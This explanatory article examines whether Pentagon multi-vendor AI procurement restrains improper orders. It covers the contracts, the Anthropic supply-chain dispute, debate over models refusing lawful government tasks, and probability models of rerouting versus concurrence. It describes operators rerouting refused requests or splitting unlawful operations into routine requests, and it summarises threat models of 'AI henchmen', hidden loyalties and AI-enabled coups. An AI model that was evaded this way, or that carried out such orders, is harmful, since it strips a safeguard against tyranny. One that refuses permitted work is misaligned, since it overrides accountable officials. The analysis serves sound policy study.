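# Does buying military and government AI from several companies create an independent check?

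## What did defence agencies buy, and what does independence mean here?

Multi-vendor procurement of artificial intelligence means buying AI models from several competing companies for use within one organisation. The US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which since 2025 has also called itself the Department of War) adopted this approach in the summer of 2025, when it signed parallel contracts with Anthropic (which makes Claude), Google (Gemini), OpenAI (ChatGPT) and xAI (Grok). Each vendor develops an AI model and sells the government access to it. All four compete to build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time.

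Armies have long bought from more than one supplier, but AI models, unlike most of what they buy, can refuse a request. If companies train their models differently, the models may refuse different things, and an official who wants something improper done may be refused by one of them. How much this restrains the official depends on who picks the model. The operator, meaning the official or commander who assigns tasks to models, may be free to take a refused task to a second model that accepts it. This is called rerouting, and it means that an extra vendor could either help stop an improper order or give the operator another way to carry it out.

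### The 2025 awards

On 14 July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced awards to the four companies with a ceiling of $200 million each (CDAO, 2025). OpenAI had received its award a month earlier. The ceilings are a poor measure of spending. Breaking Defense (2025) reported in June that the Pentagon legally committed just under $2 million to OpenAI at signing. Breaking Defense's *Anthropic, Google and xAI win $200M each from Pentagon AI chief* reports that the total for all four vendors reaches $800 million only if the Pentagon exercises every option in every contract.

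The contracts are prototype "other transaction" agreements, a flexible form not governed by the standard federal procurement rules, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI have landed Pentagon contracts*. Under such an agreement, the vendor develops and tests something new for the buyer, so the Pentagon was paying for joint development as well as access to finished software. HigherGov, a commercial database of federal contracts, shows that OpenAI's agreement was extended from June 2026 to June 2027.

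CDAO gave the purpose as "agentic AI workflows". A generative model produces text, images or a plan; an agentic system also acts on the plan. Breaking Defense gave the example of a holiday, where a generative model can suggest an itinerary and hotels, and an agent can book them with the traveller's credit card. In military use, a generative model can draft a staff document, while an agent can carry out parts of the staff work. The Pentagon did not specify the missions (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*), though it had earlier named intelligence analysis, logistics and data collection among the areas where it wanted AI. Its policy at the time severely restricted projects that would let software use lethal force without human authorisation, but did not ban them.

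A year later, a lawsuit under the Freedom of Information Act produced over 400 pages of contract papers, many of them heavily redacted. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) found an information-sharing clause in all four agreements. The vendors advise the Pentagon on its frontier AI strategy and brief it on how their models perform. The Pentagon may brief the vendors on military missions, threats and its plans for adopting AI. Engineers and policy staff from each company take part in tabletop exercises, which simulate real-world situations, and the vendors forecast the risks of their own future products. Later versions of the contracts added more deliverables, but the government blacked out their descriptions.

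The military was already using commercial models before the awards. CDAO's notice lists several ways staff could access them, including an Army workspace for large language models and the Maven Smart System, a military data and AI platform that the contractor Palantir runs. The notice also links military and civilian buying. The Pentagon was to work with the General Services Administration, which buys for other federal agencies, to use the whole government's buying power.

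### How the list of vendors grew

Of the four companies with contracts, only Anthropic at first had a model in use on the Pentagon's classified networks, through a partnership with Palantir, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* (2026). The Pentagon sorts its networks by Impact Level. Level 5 covers sensitive but unclassified material, Level 6 covers classified data, and Level 7 covers the most sensitive data, including top secret. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, later called it a mistake to have been "solely reliant on one model", as reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026).

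The unclassified side also began with one vendor, though a different one. In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a Level 5 portal meant for more than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors. At launch it offered only Google's Gemini. Officials said that Claude, ChatGPT and Grok would follow, but Claude never did, because Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out over contract terms. Kelley (2026) reported in *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* that the portal had almost 1.7 million users by July. Vincent (2026) reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* that ChatGPT and Grok arrived on 31 August 2026. Users of the Pentagon's main AI portal therefore had only one vendor for more than eight months, regardless of what the contracts allowed.

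The largest expansion on paper came on 1 May 2026, when the Pentagon announced agreements with seven companies to deploy AI on its Level 6 and Level 7 networks: Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Reflection and SpaceX. It added Oracle a few hours later (Breaking Defense, 2026). SpaceX was on the list because it had absorbed xAI (Senator Warren's office, *Letter to DoD re AI contracts*, 2026), so its model is still Grok.

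The eight vendors supply far fewer than eight independent frontier models. Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle build models, but much of what they supply is the cloud computing that runs other companies' models. TechSpot reported that Nvidia's agreement centres on its Nemotron models, which are open, so the user can inspect and modify them. (An open-weight model is one whose parameters the developer hands over, so that the user can run and alter it without the vendor.) Reflection, a start-up backed by Nvidia, had not yet released a model. Of the eight, only Google, OpenAI and SpaceX, through xAI, had also held one of the 2025 awards. DefenseScoop reported that it was unclear how many of the eight had full authorisation to run on classified networks when the Pentagon made its announcement.

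By September, users of at least one classified system had a choice of models. Michael told reporters that about 90% of classified work had moved off Claude, with the rest due to follow by the end of the month, and that all the work on Maven had moved months earlier. He also compared how Maven's users had taken to ChatGPT and to Grok, which suggests they could use both. The relevant number for any claim that several vendors restrain an operator is how many models can do the task on the operator's network. The number of signed agreements can be much higher.

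### Three meanings of independence

People who praise or criticise this arrangement often speak of independence, and they mean at least three different things by it.

When Pentagon officials talk about independence, they usually mean the state's independence from any one supplier. An unnamed official told Vincent in August 2026 that the department was building an architecture that "prevents AI vendor lock". A buyer has this independence if it can carry on when a vendor fails, falls behind or walks away. The Pentagon moved most classified work off Claude within months, which is good evidence that it has a fair amount of this independence. The question of whether multi-vendor buying mainly serves competition is about this kind of independence, which need not restrain the state. If anything, it weakens restraint, because a buyer that can easily replace a vendor loses little when that vendor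 objects.

Independence has a second meaning here, which is that a vendor can refuse the state a use or a contract term and hold to its position. Money alone should not stop a large vendor from refusing. When the awards were announced, OpenAI reported annualised revenue of $10 billion, fifty times the ceiling on its contract and thousands of times what the Pentagon had committed. But its working ties to the military are closer than those figures suggest. An amendment to OpenAI's contract, dated 27 February 2026, provides for company engineers to work inside military commands. Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher who studies AI in war, told The Intercept that such close integration casts doubt on the limits the companies say they have placed on the military.

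OpenAI draws nearly the opposite conclusion from similar facts. In its account of the agreement, it argues that its limits are easier to enforce because cleared OpenAI staff stay involved, the models run only in the cloud and the company keeps its own safety systems running. It says its Pentagon contracts exclude mass domestic surveillance, the direction of autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Both readings are plausible. Engineers on site may notice a forbidden use that headquarters would never hear about, but they may also come to share the aims of the unit they serve. What they can do when they object matters more than where they work, and the section of the amendment that might explain this, "System Oversight", is fully redacted. What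 happened when one vendor refused the Pentagon's terms also falls under this meaning of independence.

The third meaning is independence of the models' judgment from whoever gives the orders, and the idea of a check mostly rests on it. A model has some of this independence if it would refuse an official's improper request. This is why military AI that can refuse might be a safeguard, and why adding a vendor can sometimes make an improper order harder to carry out. For several models to provide more of a check than one, they must also be independent of each other, so it matters whether models from different companies judge differently. If they give the same answers, including the same wrong ones, more often than independent judges would, their judgment is correlated, and a second model adds less than it seems to.

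A model's judgment also depends on people other than the operator, including its developer and its buyer. The developer can alter it, sometimes by accident. Shortly before the July 2025 awards, as Albon noted, an update to Grok led it to produce a stream of racist and antisemitic comments. In October 2026 MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI* described new Pentagon guidance that puts the Trump administration's principles of "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality" into AI contracts. The guidance is based on a memorandum that also binds civilian agencies. Under its model terms, a vendor has 15 business days to respond to a written notice that its model's outputs may break the principles. The stated concern is accuracy and political slant, not refusal of orders. Still, the guidance gives one customer a contractual means of pressing every vendor to correct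 its models towards the same standard, which could make separately built models more alike. Buyers' ability to replace a model or change what it refuses, and the rules that might turn several vendors into a check, therefore matter mainly for independence of judgment.

### When a model refuses and when a vendor refuses

A model refusal happens when a model declines a particular request because of how its developer trained or filtered it. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reports, for example, that the consumer version of ChatGPT, when asked to help prioritise drone strikes on enemy combatants, replied that it could not provide such a scheme. A vendor refusal happens when the company declines a use or a contract term, whatever its model would do. In early 2026, Anthropic refused to sign a follow-up agreement for classified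 networks unless the contract ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

A vendor can refuse a use in its contract, or its model can refuse a request, and either can happen without the other. While Anthropic was still negotiating, Semafor's *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT* reported that OpenAI had accepted a clause allowing "all lawful uses" but was supplying the same ChatGPT that civilians use, with its standard guardrails. OpenAI's model could therefore still refuse a lawful request. Google and xAI had also accepted the clause, and had removed some of the restrictions on their models. A vendor may also forbid a use in its contract while its model helps with every step, because the model handles one request at a time with little information about its purpose.

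Vendor refusals and model refusals also differ in who learns of them. A vendor refusal covers a whole class of uses in advance, and the buyer's senior officials have to deal with it. In Anthropic's case, the public heard about it too. A model refusal may be known only to the user, who can reword the request or try another model. Lauren Kahn, an analyst at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and a former Pentagon adviser, told DefenseScoop that access to a variety of models would let users "shop around" and learn how the systems differ. She was talking about quality and speed, but the same access would also let users take a refused request to another model.

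A refusal by the consumer product also does not show what a military version would do. The papers that The Intercept obtained include a contract document describing OpenAI models for national security with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says that this was a Pentagon draft, that OpenAI rejected the wording and that the signed contract does not contain it. A Pentagon spokesman likewise said that the phrase appears in no active contract with OpenAI. A government lawyer had first confirmed that the document was the signed version, but then withdrew the confirmation. Even by OpenAI's account, the Pentagon asked for a model that would seldom refuse.

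Anthropic's case eventually involved both kinds of refusal. After the company held to its terms, the Pentagon used two separate laws to declare it a supply chain risk, a formal finding that lets an agency exclude a supplier from its own systems and those of its contractors. A federal court in California ruled against one designation in August 2026, and a divided appeals court in Washington upheld the other at the end of September. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed that request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the judges who upheld the designation relied in part on instances in which Claude had reportedly refused government tasks, even though Anthropic had later resolved them. The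 court thus treated a model's refusals, which might make it a check on its operator, as evidence that its vendor was a risk to national security.

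## Why might military AI that can refuse be a safeguard, and who objects?

The case for military AI that can refuse starts from the fact that a ruler needs soldiers and officials to carry out an unlawful order. Staff officers have to plan the operation, commanders pass on the orders, drivers move the troops, and somebody has to fire. Any of them can refuse, stall, do the job badly or report the order. If software takes over their work, the ruler no longer needs their agreement, and the only refusals left are those that developers have built into the software.

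### What made refusal effective in Moscow

In August 1991 a group of senior Soviet officials, including the vice-president, the defence minister and the head of the KGB, confined President Mikhail Gorbachev to his holiday home in Crimea and declared a state of emergency. Boris Yeltsin, the elected president of the Russian republic, denounced the takeover as an illegal coup from the republic's parliament building in Moscow, and tens of thousands of people gathered outside to protect it. The plotters prepared to storm the building in the early hours of 21 August, with paratroopers and Interior Ministry troops clearing a way through the crowd for the KGB's Alpha unit. Officers who scouted the site warned of heavy bloodshed. Alpha's officers refused to attack, commanders of the other forces held back, and the assault never took place. Three young men died that night in a clash with armoured vehicles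 nearby. The defence minister withdrew the troops later that day, and the coup collapsed. Those involved have since given conflicting accounts of who refused first.

The plotters had far more troops than they needed, but their plan required many people to act together across separate organisations, each with its own commanders. Officers could see the crowd and hear of one another's doubts, and once one force hesitated, going ahead became more dangerous for the rest. Anyone who joined the assault might kill fellow citizens and stand trial if the coup failed. Refusing was also dangerous, but less so for an officer whose colleagues were refusing too. Soldiers have obeyed unlawful orders often enough that nobody should count on such an outcome, but when an operation depends on many people, refusals at least have a chance of stopping it.

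### What changes when software does the work

In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) apply this reasoning to a government that relies on AI agents. They argue that an elected leader who wants to become a dictator needs the army, the police and the civil service, and that the imperfect loyalty of the people in them is a significant safeguard against tyranny. They use the term "AI henchmen" for agents that are loyal to whoever instructs them and consider the law only because breaking it could hurt that person. A henchman would therefore obey most laws most of the time, but would break the law when the person instructing it stood to gain and was unlikely to be punished, which is true more often of a head of state with wide legal immunity than of most people.

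Human subordinates usually lack that immunity. In her dissent in *Trump v. United States*, the 2024 Supreme Court case on presidential immunity, Justice Sonia Sotomayor imagined a president ordering a Navy SEAL team to assassinate a political rival. According to an essay in Lawfare, members of the military would have a legal duty to refuse whether or not the president was immune, and the threat of prosecution gives them a strong reason to do so. An AI agent can't be deterred this way because it can't be imprisoned.

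*Law-Following AI* updates Sotomayor's example with a hypothetical set in 2032. A president who is losing an election sends a secret order through an AI adviser to a team of AI cyber agents. The agents learn the rival's travel plans, take control of his self-driving campaign bus and steer it off a bridge. The example illustrates how a president could attack a rival without any other person agreeing to carry out the order.

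In a less dramatic example from the same article, a prison warden forges a doctor's note so that the pharmacist withholds a prisoner's medicine, and the prisoner's eyesight is permanently damaged. The prisoner can sue a human warden under federal civil rights law. If an AI agent runs the prison and does the same thing, the article argues, he may have nobody to sue, because the agent is not a legal person, the state has immunity and the medical staff were deceived. In an army, the people who still carry out the last step of an operation can refuse it only if they know what it is for, and an AI agent that writes their instructions could hide that from them.

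Legal scholars disagree about how well lawsuits and fines would control private companies' AI agents. In *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026) report that few participants disputed that liability would deter government AI less than it deters government employees. The workshop's organisers support law-following AI, so this agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from a more sceptical group. Still, the reasons for it, such as official immunity and the possibility of pardons, are familiar from cases that involve only people.

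Armies are some way from having the agents described in *Law-Following AI*, which can do anything a human expert can do at a computer. The article acknowledged in 2025 that no such agents existed. A military that uses AI to draft plans and sort intelligence still needs people to act on the results, and those people can refuse. This safeguard weakens each time a model takes over a task that someone might have refused.

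### One model, many copies

Replacing a thousand soldiers with a thousand copies of one model removes the fear of punishment, and it also makes the decisions less independent. Each soldier decides whether to obey an order, influenced by their own upbringing, friends and conscience. The copies share the same parameters, so the developer's training largely determines in advance how they all respond. If that training didn't cover a certain kind of order, or somebody tampered with it, every copy has the same flaw.

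Copies of a model can respond differently to the same request because most models generate text with some randomness. Small changes in wording can also change the response. This variation tends to help the operator, who can resend a refused request and needs only one copy to comply.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, make a closely related argument about seizures of power. They see danger in AI systems that are openly loyal to a single leader, in systems whose makers have given them hidden loyalties, and in a small group's exclusive access to the most capable models. Their remedies include rules against helping with coups, both in the documents that set out how models should behave and in government contracts. They also want several independent parties to have access to powerful AI. This would give a leader's opponents capable tools of their own, but it would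 not by itself make a leader's order depend on the agreement of models from different developers.

Buying from several developers could restore some of the variety of judgment lost when AI replaces soldiers. If one company's training missed a kind of unlawful order, another's might cover it, and anyone planting a hidden loyalty would have to do so at more than one company. How much models from different companies differ still has to be measured. Even if they differ a great deal, a handful of vendors would provide only a handful of separate judgments, compared with many thousands in a human army.

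The other conditions that helped in Moscow are harder to reproduce. A model's refusal may appear only on one user's screen, where it gives nobody else a reason to hesitate. The model risks nothing by accepting, and one model's refusal does not make the others in use more likely to refuse. AI does have one advantage over soldiers, which is that a developer or an inspector can test a model with thousands of unlawful orders before anyone deploys it, whereas nobody can rehearse how an army will respond to an order to fire on a crowd. The results would be some evidence of how the model will behave, as long as the operator then uses the same model and cannot alter it.

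### Building AI that follows the law

*Law-Following AI* proposes to use that advantage. A law-following AI works for its principal but refuses illegal instructions, and also refuses to use illegal means for a lawful task. The paper would require this of agents in high-stakes government roles. Each agent would have to pass an evaluation before deployment, because immunity makes later penalties a weak deterrent. Congress could also void any official action by an agent that had not passed. The proposal puts the most weight on constitutional and criminal law and does not require perfect obedience to every law. Because the law is often unclear, an agent could take some actions that might turn out to be illegal.

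The proposal applies to each agent separately, so a government that bought everything from one vendor could satisfy it. If the proposal fully succeeded, one law-following model would be enough to stop a plainly unlawful order. A second vendor would be insurance in case the first vendor's model failed to follow the law.

Such failures are likely, because the model has to recognise that an order is illegal, and in a military system the operator largely controls which facts the model receives. The operator can divide an unlawful operation into requests that each look routine, such as finding a vehicle's route or checking a network for weaknesses. Models have improved quickly at legal tests, but exams supply the relevant facts. On LegalBench, a set of legal reasoning tasks, GPT-4 applied rules to facts correctly 82.2% of the time but recalled the rules correctly only 59.2% of the time. According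 to O'Keefe and colleagues, GPT-5 scored almost twenty percentage points higher on LegalBench than GPT-3.5, and OpenAI's o3 earned several A+ grades on law school exams.

Another question is whose reading of the law the model should follow. *Law-Following AI* considers having AI agents predict what a court would decide. That ties them to a recognised authority, but many of the rules that bind the executive branch are unlikely ever to reach a court, and military orders raise a good number of these. The President can also issue interpretations of the law that bind the rest of the executive branch, usually through the Attorney General and the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. *Law-Following AI* leaves open whether a law could require government AI to refuse an order that rests on such an interpretation.

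How well refusal works as a safeguard depends heavily on whether the model must accept the government's legal opinions. A president who gives an unlawful order will often have a legal opinion that it is lawful. If the model must accept that opinion, it will refuse only orders so plainly unlawful that no government lawyer would defend them. Allowing the model to reject the opinion would let a company's training override the government's official view of the law, which is close to what critics of Anthropic object to.

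### The objection from legitimacy

These critics hold that elected governments, not companies or their models, should decide on lawful military action. When the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply chain risk in March 2026, it said the dispute was about being able to use technology for all lawful purposes (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026, *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as ‘supply chain risk’*). It said it would not let a vendor "insert itself into the chain of command", and that a company's limits on lawful uses of such important technology would endanger troops.

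The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank founded by former officials of the first Trump administration, relies more on the constitution. It filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the Washington appeal. In O'Neill (2026), *AFPI files amicus brief supporting government authority in Anthropic case*, its chief legal affairs officer argues that decisions about war belong to officials who are accountable under the constitution, and that company chief executives should not be able to take them over through contract terms.

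After Anthropic won in California, AFPI conceded that a company may criticise the government and decline its business (Thayer, 2026, *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*). But it argued that a company cannot expect to become part of military systems and keep "a private veto over lawful operations". It said a vendor that can withhold or alter a critical technology, or attach conditions to it, creates a risk for the military even if the vendor has no wish to sabotage anything.

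Heidy Khlaaf reaches a similar principle from a very different starting point. She is chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the power of large technology companies, and she used to work on safety at OpenAI. She told The Intercept that private corporations can now make decisions in war that are "ultimately state obligations". Her examples were the guardrails that limit what a military can do with a model and the targets the model recommends.

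Khlaaf's second example separates her from the Pentagon and AFPI, which would be satisfied if vendors dropped their restrictions on lawful use. She would object even then, because a company's model would still be helping to choose targets, and with fewer safeguards. She also worried about the request for models with "minimal refusal rates", which she thought probably meant little or no protection. Taken to its conclusion, her argument counts against using commercial models for such work at all.

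All these versions of the objection have force. Voters can remove a president, but they have no say over who runs Anthropic or OpenAI, or over what either company teaches its models to refuse. Companies can also get this wrong. *Law-Following AI* describes how, in early 2024, Google's image generator, adjusted to produce more diverse pictures, showed German soldiers of 1943 as racially diverse and refused to draw a white couple. Many people concluded that AI company employees were building their own politics into their products. A military system with a similar flaw could refuse to give troops help that they need and that the law allows.

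### How far the replies reach

One reply is that soldiers must already refuse some orders. US military law presumes that an order is lawful, and a soldier who disobeys risks punishment, but the presumption does not cover a patently illegal order, such as an order to commit a crime. If soldiers must refuse to murder a president's rival, a model that declines to plan the murder takes no decision away from elected officials, because they had no authority to order it.

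This reply is sound, but it covers a narrow range of cases. Soldiers must refuse manifestly illegal orders, but they have no general right to second-guess the rest. Unlike vendors, soldiers also belong to the institution they restrain and have sworn an oath to the constitution. A court-martial can punish them for refusing a lawful order, which discourages frivolous refusals. A model faces no such punishment, so somebody else has to keep its refusals within bounds, for example by testing how often it declines lawful requests.

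Supporters of law-following AI also distinguish refusing an unlawful order from vetoing a lawful policy. A model that refuses only what the law forbids is enforcing decisions that elected legislators made. O'Keefe and colleagues add that statutes, court rulings and constitutions are easier to identify than an agreed list of moral principles and usually more precise, and that courts exist to settle disputes about them. Refusing unlawful orders is consistent with the Pentagon's stated principle, since a demand to use AI for all *lawful* purposes gives no right to use it for unlawful ones. Limiting refusals to unlawful orders also answers most of AFPI's argument about accountability.

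This does not fully answer AFPI's practical argument. O'Neill states that once a company is closely involved in national security work, the government may treat "uncertainty" and "conditionality" as supply chain concerns. A model that refuses unlawful orders is conditional by design, and because it will sometimes misjudge, commanders cannot be certain that it will help with a lawful order. Applied in full, this standard would rule out every form of refusal, including the kind the law requires of soldiers. A more defensible standard would depend on how often a model wrongly refuses and how quickly a responsible person can correct it.

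Neither reply covers lawful uses that a vendor dislikes, and much of Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon concerned such uses. Some of the surveillance and autonomous weapons work that Anthropic wanted to exclude would be illegal, but if all of it were, the phrase "all lawful purposes" would already have excluded it, leaving much less to argue about. Anthropic therefore needs a different defence for refusing the lawful uses.

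Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the exceptions concerned "high-level usage areas, and not operational decision-making", according to O'Brien and Toropin. The distinction is fair as it applies to the chain of command, because a commander who knows before an operation that a tool is not available for autonomous weapons can plan around it, while a refusal during the operation is much harder to deal with. But even an exclusion known in advance puts some lawful choices out of reach for as long as the military depends on that vendor.

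Another defence is that the law has not caught up with AI. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) warns that laws written for people may fail where an action is harmless when a person does it but harmful when AI does it at great speed or scale. Surveillance is an example. An analyst who pieces together one person's movements from information anyone may lawfully obtain does limited damage, but a system that did the same for a whole population would change the relation between citizens and the state. This is a good reason for Congress to act, but a weaker reason for a company to set the limit instead, and it doesn't settle which company's limit should apply when several disagree.

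The best defence of a vendor that refuses lawful uses is therefore the ordinary freedom not to sell, which Thayer also accepts. A government that dislikes the terms can buy elsewhere, but that does not give it a right to punish the seller. Former defence and national security officials made this point in a letter to lawmakers that called the designation a "category error". According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the government had also banned defence contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military. The argument about who should command the armed forces does not require such a ban.

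This freedom is less of a threat to the government when it has several vendors. The fear of a private veto was most reasonable while Anthropic was the only AI company with a model on the Pentagon's classified networks. Lockheed Martin said it would follow the government's direction and look to other providers, and it expected "minimal impacts" because it did not depend on any single vendor. But being easy to replace weakens a vendor's objection to unlawful uses as much as its objection to lawful ones.

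The variety that makes several developers attractive as a safeguard is hard to reconcile with the replies to the legitimacy objection. Companies differ most openly over which lawful uses they dislike, and their refusals have the weakest claim to respect there. Their claim is strongest where they enforce the law, but if every developer trained its models to follow the same law perfectly, the models would all refuse the same orders and a second one would add nothing. A second model can help when models are imperfect, especially on orders whose legality is in doubt. *Law-Following AI* warns that if one judge's interpretation changed the behaviour of every law-following agent at once, that judge's mistakes would spread to all of them, and suggests that a panel of randomly chosen judges might decide such disputes. Models from several developers could likewise give separate readings of the same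 law, but unlike a panel's decision, those readings would not bind an operator who is free to choose the model that agrees.

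## When does adding a vendor make an improper order harder to carry out?

Adding a vendor makes an improper order harder to carry out when every model has to accept a task before it goes ahead, because the new vendor's model might refuse. If the operator may instead reroute a refused task, an extra vendor makes the order easier to carry out by giving the operator another model to try.

A simple probability calculation shows how large the difference is. The refusal rates below are illustrative, not estimates of how real military models behave.

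### Free choice and full concurrence

Suppose each of n models refuses a certain improper order with probability r, and assume for now that the refusals are independent, so one model's refusal doesn't change the probability that another refuses. Under free choice, the operator needs only one model to comply, so the order fails only if all n refuse, which has probability rⁿ.

A concurrence rule lets an action go ahead only if two or more separate judges agree. The strictest form, full concurrence, requires all n models to accept. If each model refuses with probability r, they all accept with probability (1 − r)ⁿ, and the chance that at least one refuses and stops the order is 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ.

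If r is 0.5, a single model stops the order half the time. Buying three more lowers that to 6.25% under free choice and raises it to 93.75% under full concurrence.

Under free choice, an order is stopped only if every vendor's model refuses it. Each new vendor multiplies the chance of stopping the order by its model's refusal rate, which can't exceed 100%, so adding a vendor never makes the order harder to carry out. Four models would each have to refuse about 84% of the time to protect as well as one model that refuses half the time. Under full concurrence, every model must accept the order, so each new vendor multiplies the chance of it going ahead by its model's acceptance rate, and adding a vendor never makes the order easier to carry out.

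Engineers use the same formulas to work out how reliable a machine is. According to *Assessing Product Reliability*, a handbook from the US standards institute NIST, a parallel system works as long as at least one component works, while a series system fails if any component fails. For an operator who wants a task done, the models are in parallel under free choice and in series under full concurrence. A buyer worried about outages wants them in parallel, which is roughly what Pentagon officials mean by avoiding dependence on one vendor. But that arrangement also lets the operator get the task done when one vendor's model refuses, as long as another complies.

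*The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1985) studies the same choice in organisations, comparing two ways of arranging fallible decision makers who accept or reject projects. In a "polyarchy", a project that one firm rejects goes to a second firm, which may accept it. In a "hierarchy", a second bureau sees only the projects that the first has approved, and both have to accept. If each decision maker accepts a project with probability p, the polyarchy's chance of accepting it is higher by 2p(1 − p). When p is 0.5, the polyarchy accepts 75% of projects and the hierarchy 25%. The gap disappears if p is 0 or 1, so the arrangement matters only when each judgment is uncertain. If every model were certain to refuse an improper order, it wouldn't matter how many of them the operator tried.

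Philosophers call the free-choice result the unilateralist's curse. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers a group of agents who all want what is best for everyone and can each act alone. The more agents there are, the more likely it is that at least one will overestimate the value of a harmful action and take it. In the paper's example, a single agent makes this mistake about 16% of the time, but with four agents the chance that at least one makes it is about 50%. An operator who tries several models is more dangerous than this, because he is looking for one that makes the mistake.

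One proposed remedy is for each agent to be more cautious when it knows that others could also act. A developer could apply this by training its model to assume that another vendor's model has already refused the request. This would probably cause more wrongful refusals and might reduce the developer's sales.

Some vendors' models may be stricter than others. Suppose one refuses the order 90% of the time and three others each refuse it 10% of the time. Under free choice, the four stop the order only about 0.09% of the time. Under full concurrence, they stop it 92.7% of the time, only slightly more than the 90% that the strict model would stop alone.

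The average refusal rate of these four models is 30%. If all four refused at that rate, they would stop the order 0.8% of the time under free choice and 76% of the time under full concurrence. Differences in strictness between vendors therefore make free choice weaker and full concurrence stronger. In an arrangement between the two, a fixed procedure gives each task to one model at random, and nobody can move a refused task. The four unequal models would then stop the order 30% of the time.

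### What similarity does

These calculations assume that the models decide independently, but models from different companies may share training data, methods and blind spots. How much their judgments overlap has to be measured. A simple way to calculate the effect of an overlap is to assume that, with probability c, all the models give the same answer, as if they were one model, and that otherwise they decide independently.

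The chance of stopping an improper order is then cr + (1 − c)rⁿ under free choice and cr + (1 − c)(1 − (1 − r)ⁿ) under full concurrence. In both formulas, cr is the chance that the models act as a single model and refuse. The table shows how often the models stop an order that each refuses half the time.

| Number of models | Free choice, independent | Full concurrence, independent | Free choice, c = 0.6 | Full concurrence, c = 0.6 |
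|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 25% | 75% | 40% | 60% |
| 4 | 6.25% | 93.75% | 32.5% | 67.5% |
| 8 | 0.4% | 99.6% | 30.2% | 69.8% |

The more similar the models are, the closer both results come to the 50% that a single model would give. Full concurrence, where every model must agree, then stops fewer improper orders, because the second, third and fourth models are less likely to catch what the first missed. Rerouting a refused request to another model also works less often, because that model is more likely to refuse it too.

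With c at 0.6, the chance of stopping the order can't fall below 30% under free choice or rise above 70% under full concurrence, however many models the government buys. Most of the change comes with the first few vendors. Going from four to eight changes the chance by little more than two percentage points under either rule.

Nuclear engineers face a similar limit with backup equipment. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) describes a "beta factor" model that divides a component's failures into those that affect it alone and those that affect the whole group at once. Backups help with the first kind of failure but not the second. The NRC's handbook notes that a different manufacturer does not necessarily mean a different design. Even different designs can share a weak part, as happened at the Sequoyah plant in 1998, when the packing failed in both motor-driven and turbine-driven pumps.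 Similarly, two AI vendors could train different products on much the same data.

AI-written software gives another reason not to assume independence. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) found almost four times as many simultaneous failures among 48 programs as independence would predict, though majority votes among three programs still cut the average number of failures by about two-thirds. These failures were coding errors, not refusals, so they don't give a value for c.

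In the simple model, c is also the ordinary correlation coefficient between any two models' decisions. Research on voting often describes correlation differently, with an outside "opinion leader" whose choice each voter copies with some probability. *Bridging Dependence* (Karge, 2026) shows that if the leader and the voters are equally competent, the correlation between two voters is the square of that probability. A correlation of 0.6 therefore means each voter copies the leader about 77% of the time.

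For four models that each refuse half the time, the opinion-leader version gives 31% under free choice and 69% under full concurrence, close to the 32.5% and 67.5% in the table. How the models come to agree makes little difference in this example, but it can matter more in others. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) reports that groups with the same correlations between pairs of voters can differ greatly in how often their majority is right.

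A concurrence rule works best when models make different mistakes, but if an operator can choose which model to use, the same differences make it easier to get round a refusal. In the extreme case, two models would each refuse half of all improper orders, and each would accept the half that the other refuses. Together they would stop every improper order if both had to agree, and none if the operator could choose between them.

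An operator who can choose freely among vendors is stopped only if all their models refuse, so a shared refusal can provide a check that diversity can't. If each of four models refuses a certain kind of order 99% of the time, all four will refuse it 96% of the time, even if they decide independently. If one of them instead refuses only 10% of the time, that figure falls to just under 10%. A shared refusal is most likely for orders that nearly everyone would recognise as criminal, such as an order to murder a political rival. It is much less likely for surveillance whose legality is disputed.

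Similar models offer no protection when they all accept the order. With r at 0.5 and c at 0.6, all the models act as one and accept the order 30% of the time, and a concurrence rule can't stop it in those cases. If a buyer persuaded every vendor to remove the same refusal, the models would become more alike and r would fall, which would weaken the protection under both rules.

### The price of requiring agreement

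Models also refuse proper orders by mistake, and under full concurrence one mistaken refusal is enough to block an order. If four models each wrongly refuse 2% of proper orders, and do so independently, full concurrence blocks about 7.8% of them, compared with 2% for a single model. Under free choice, wrongful refusals almost never block a proper order, because all four models would have to refuse it. When the models are more similar, full concurrence blocks fewer proper orders (about 4.3% with c at 0.6), but it is also a weaker check on improper ones.

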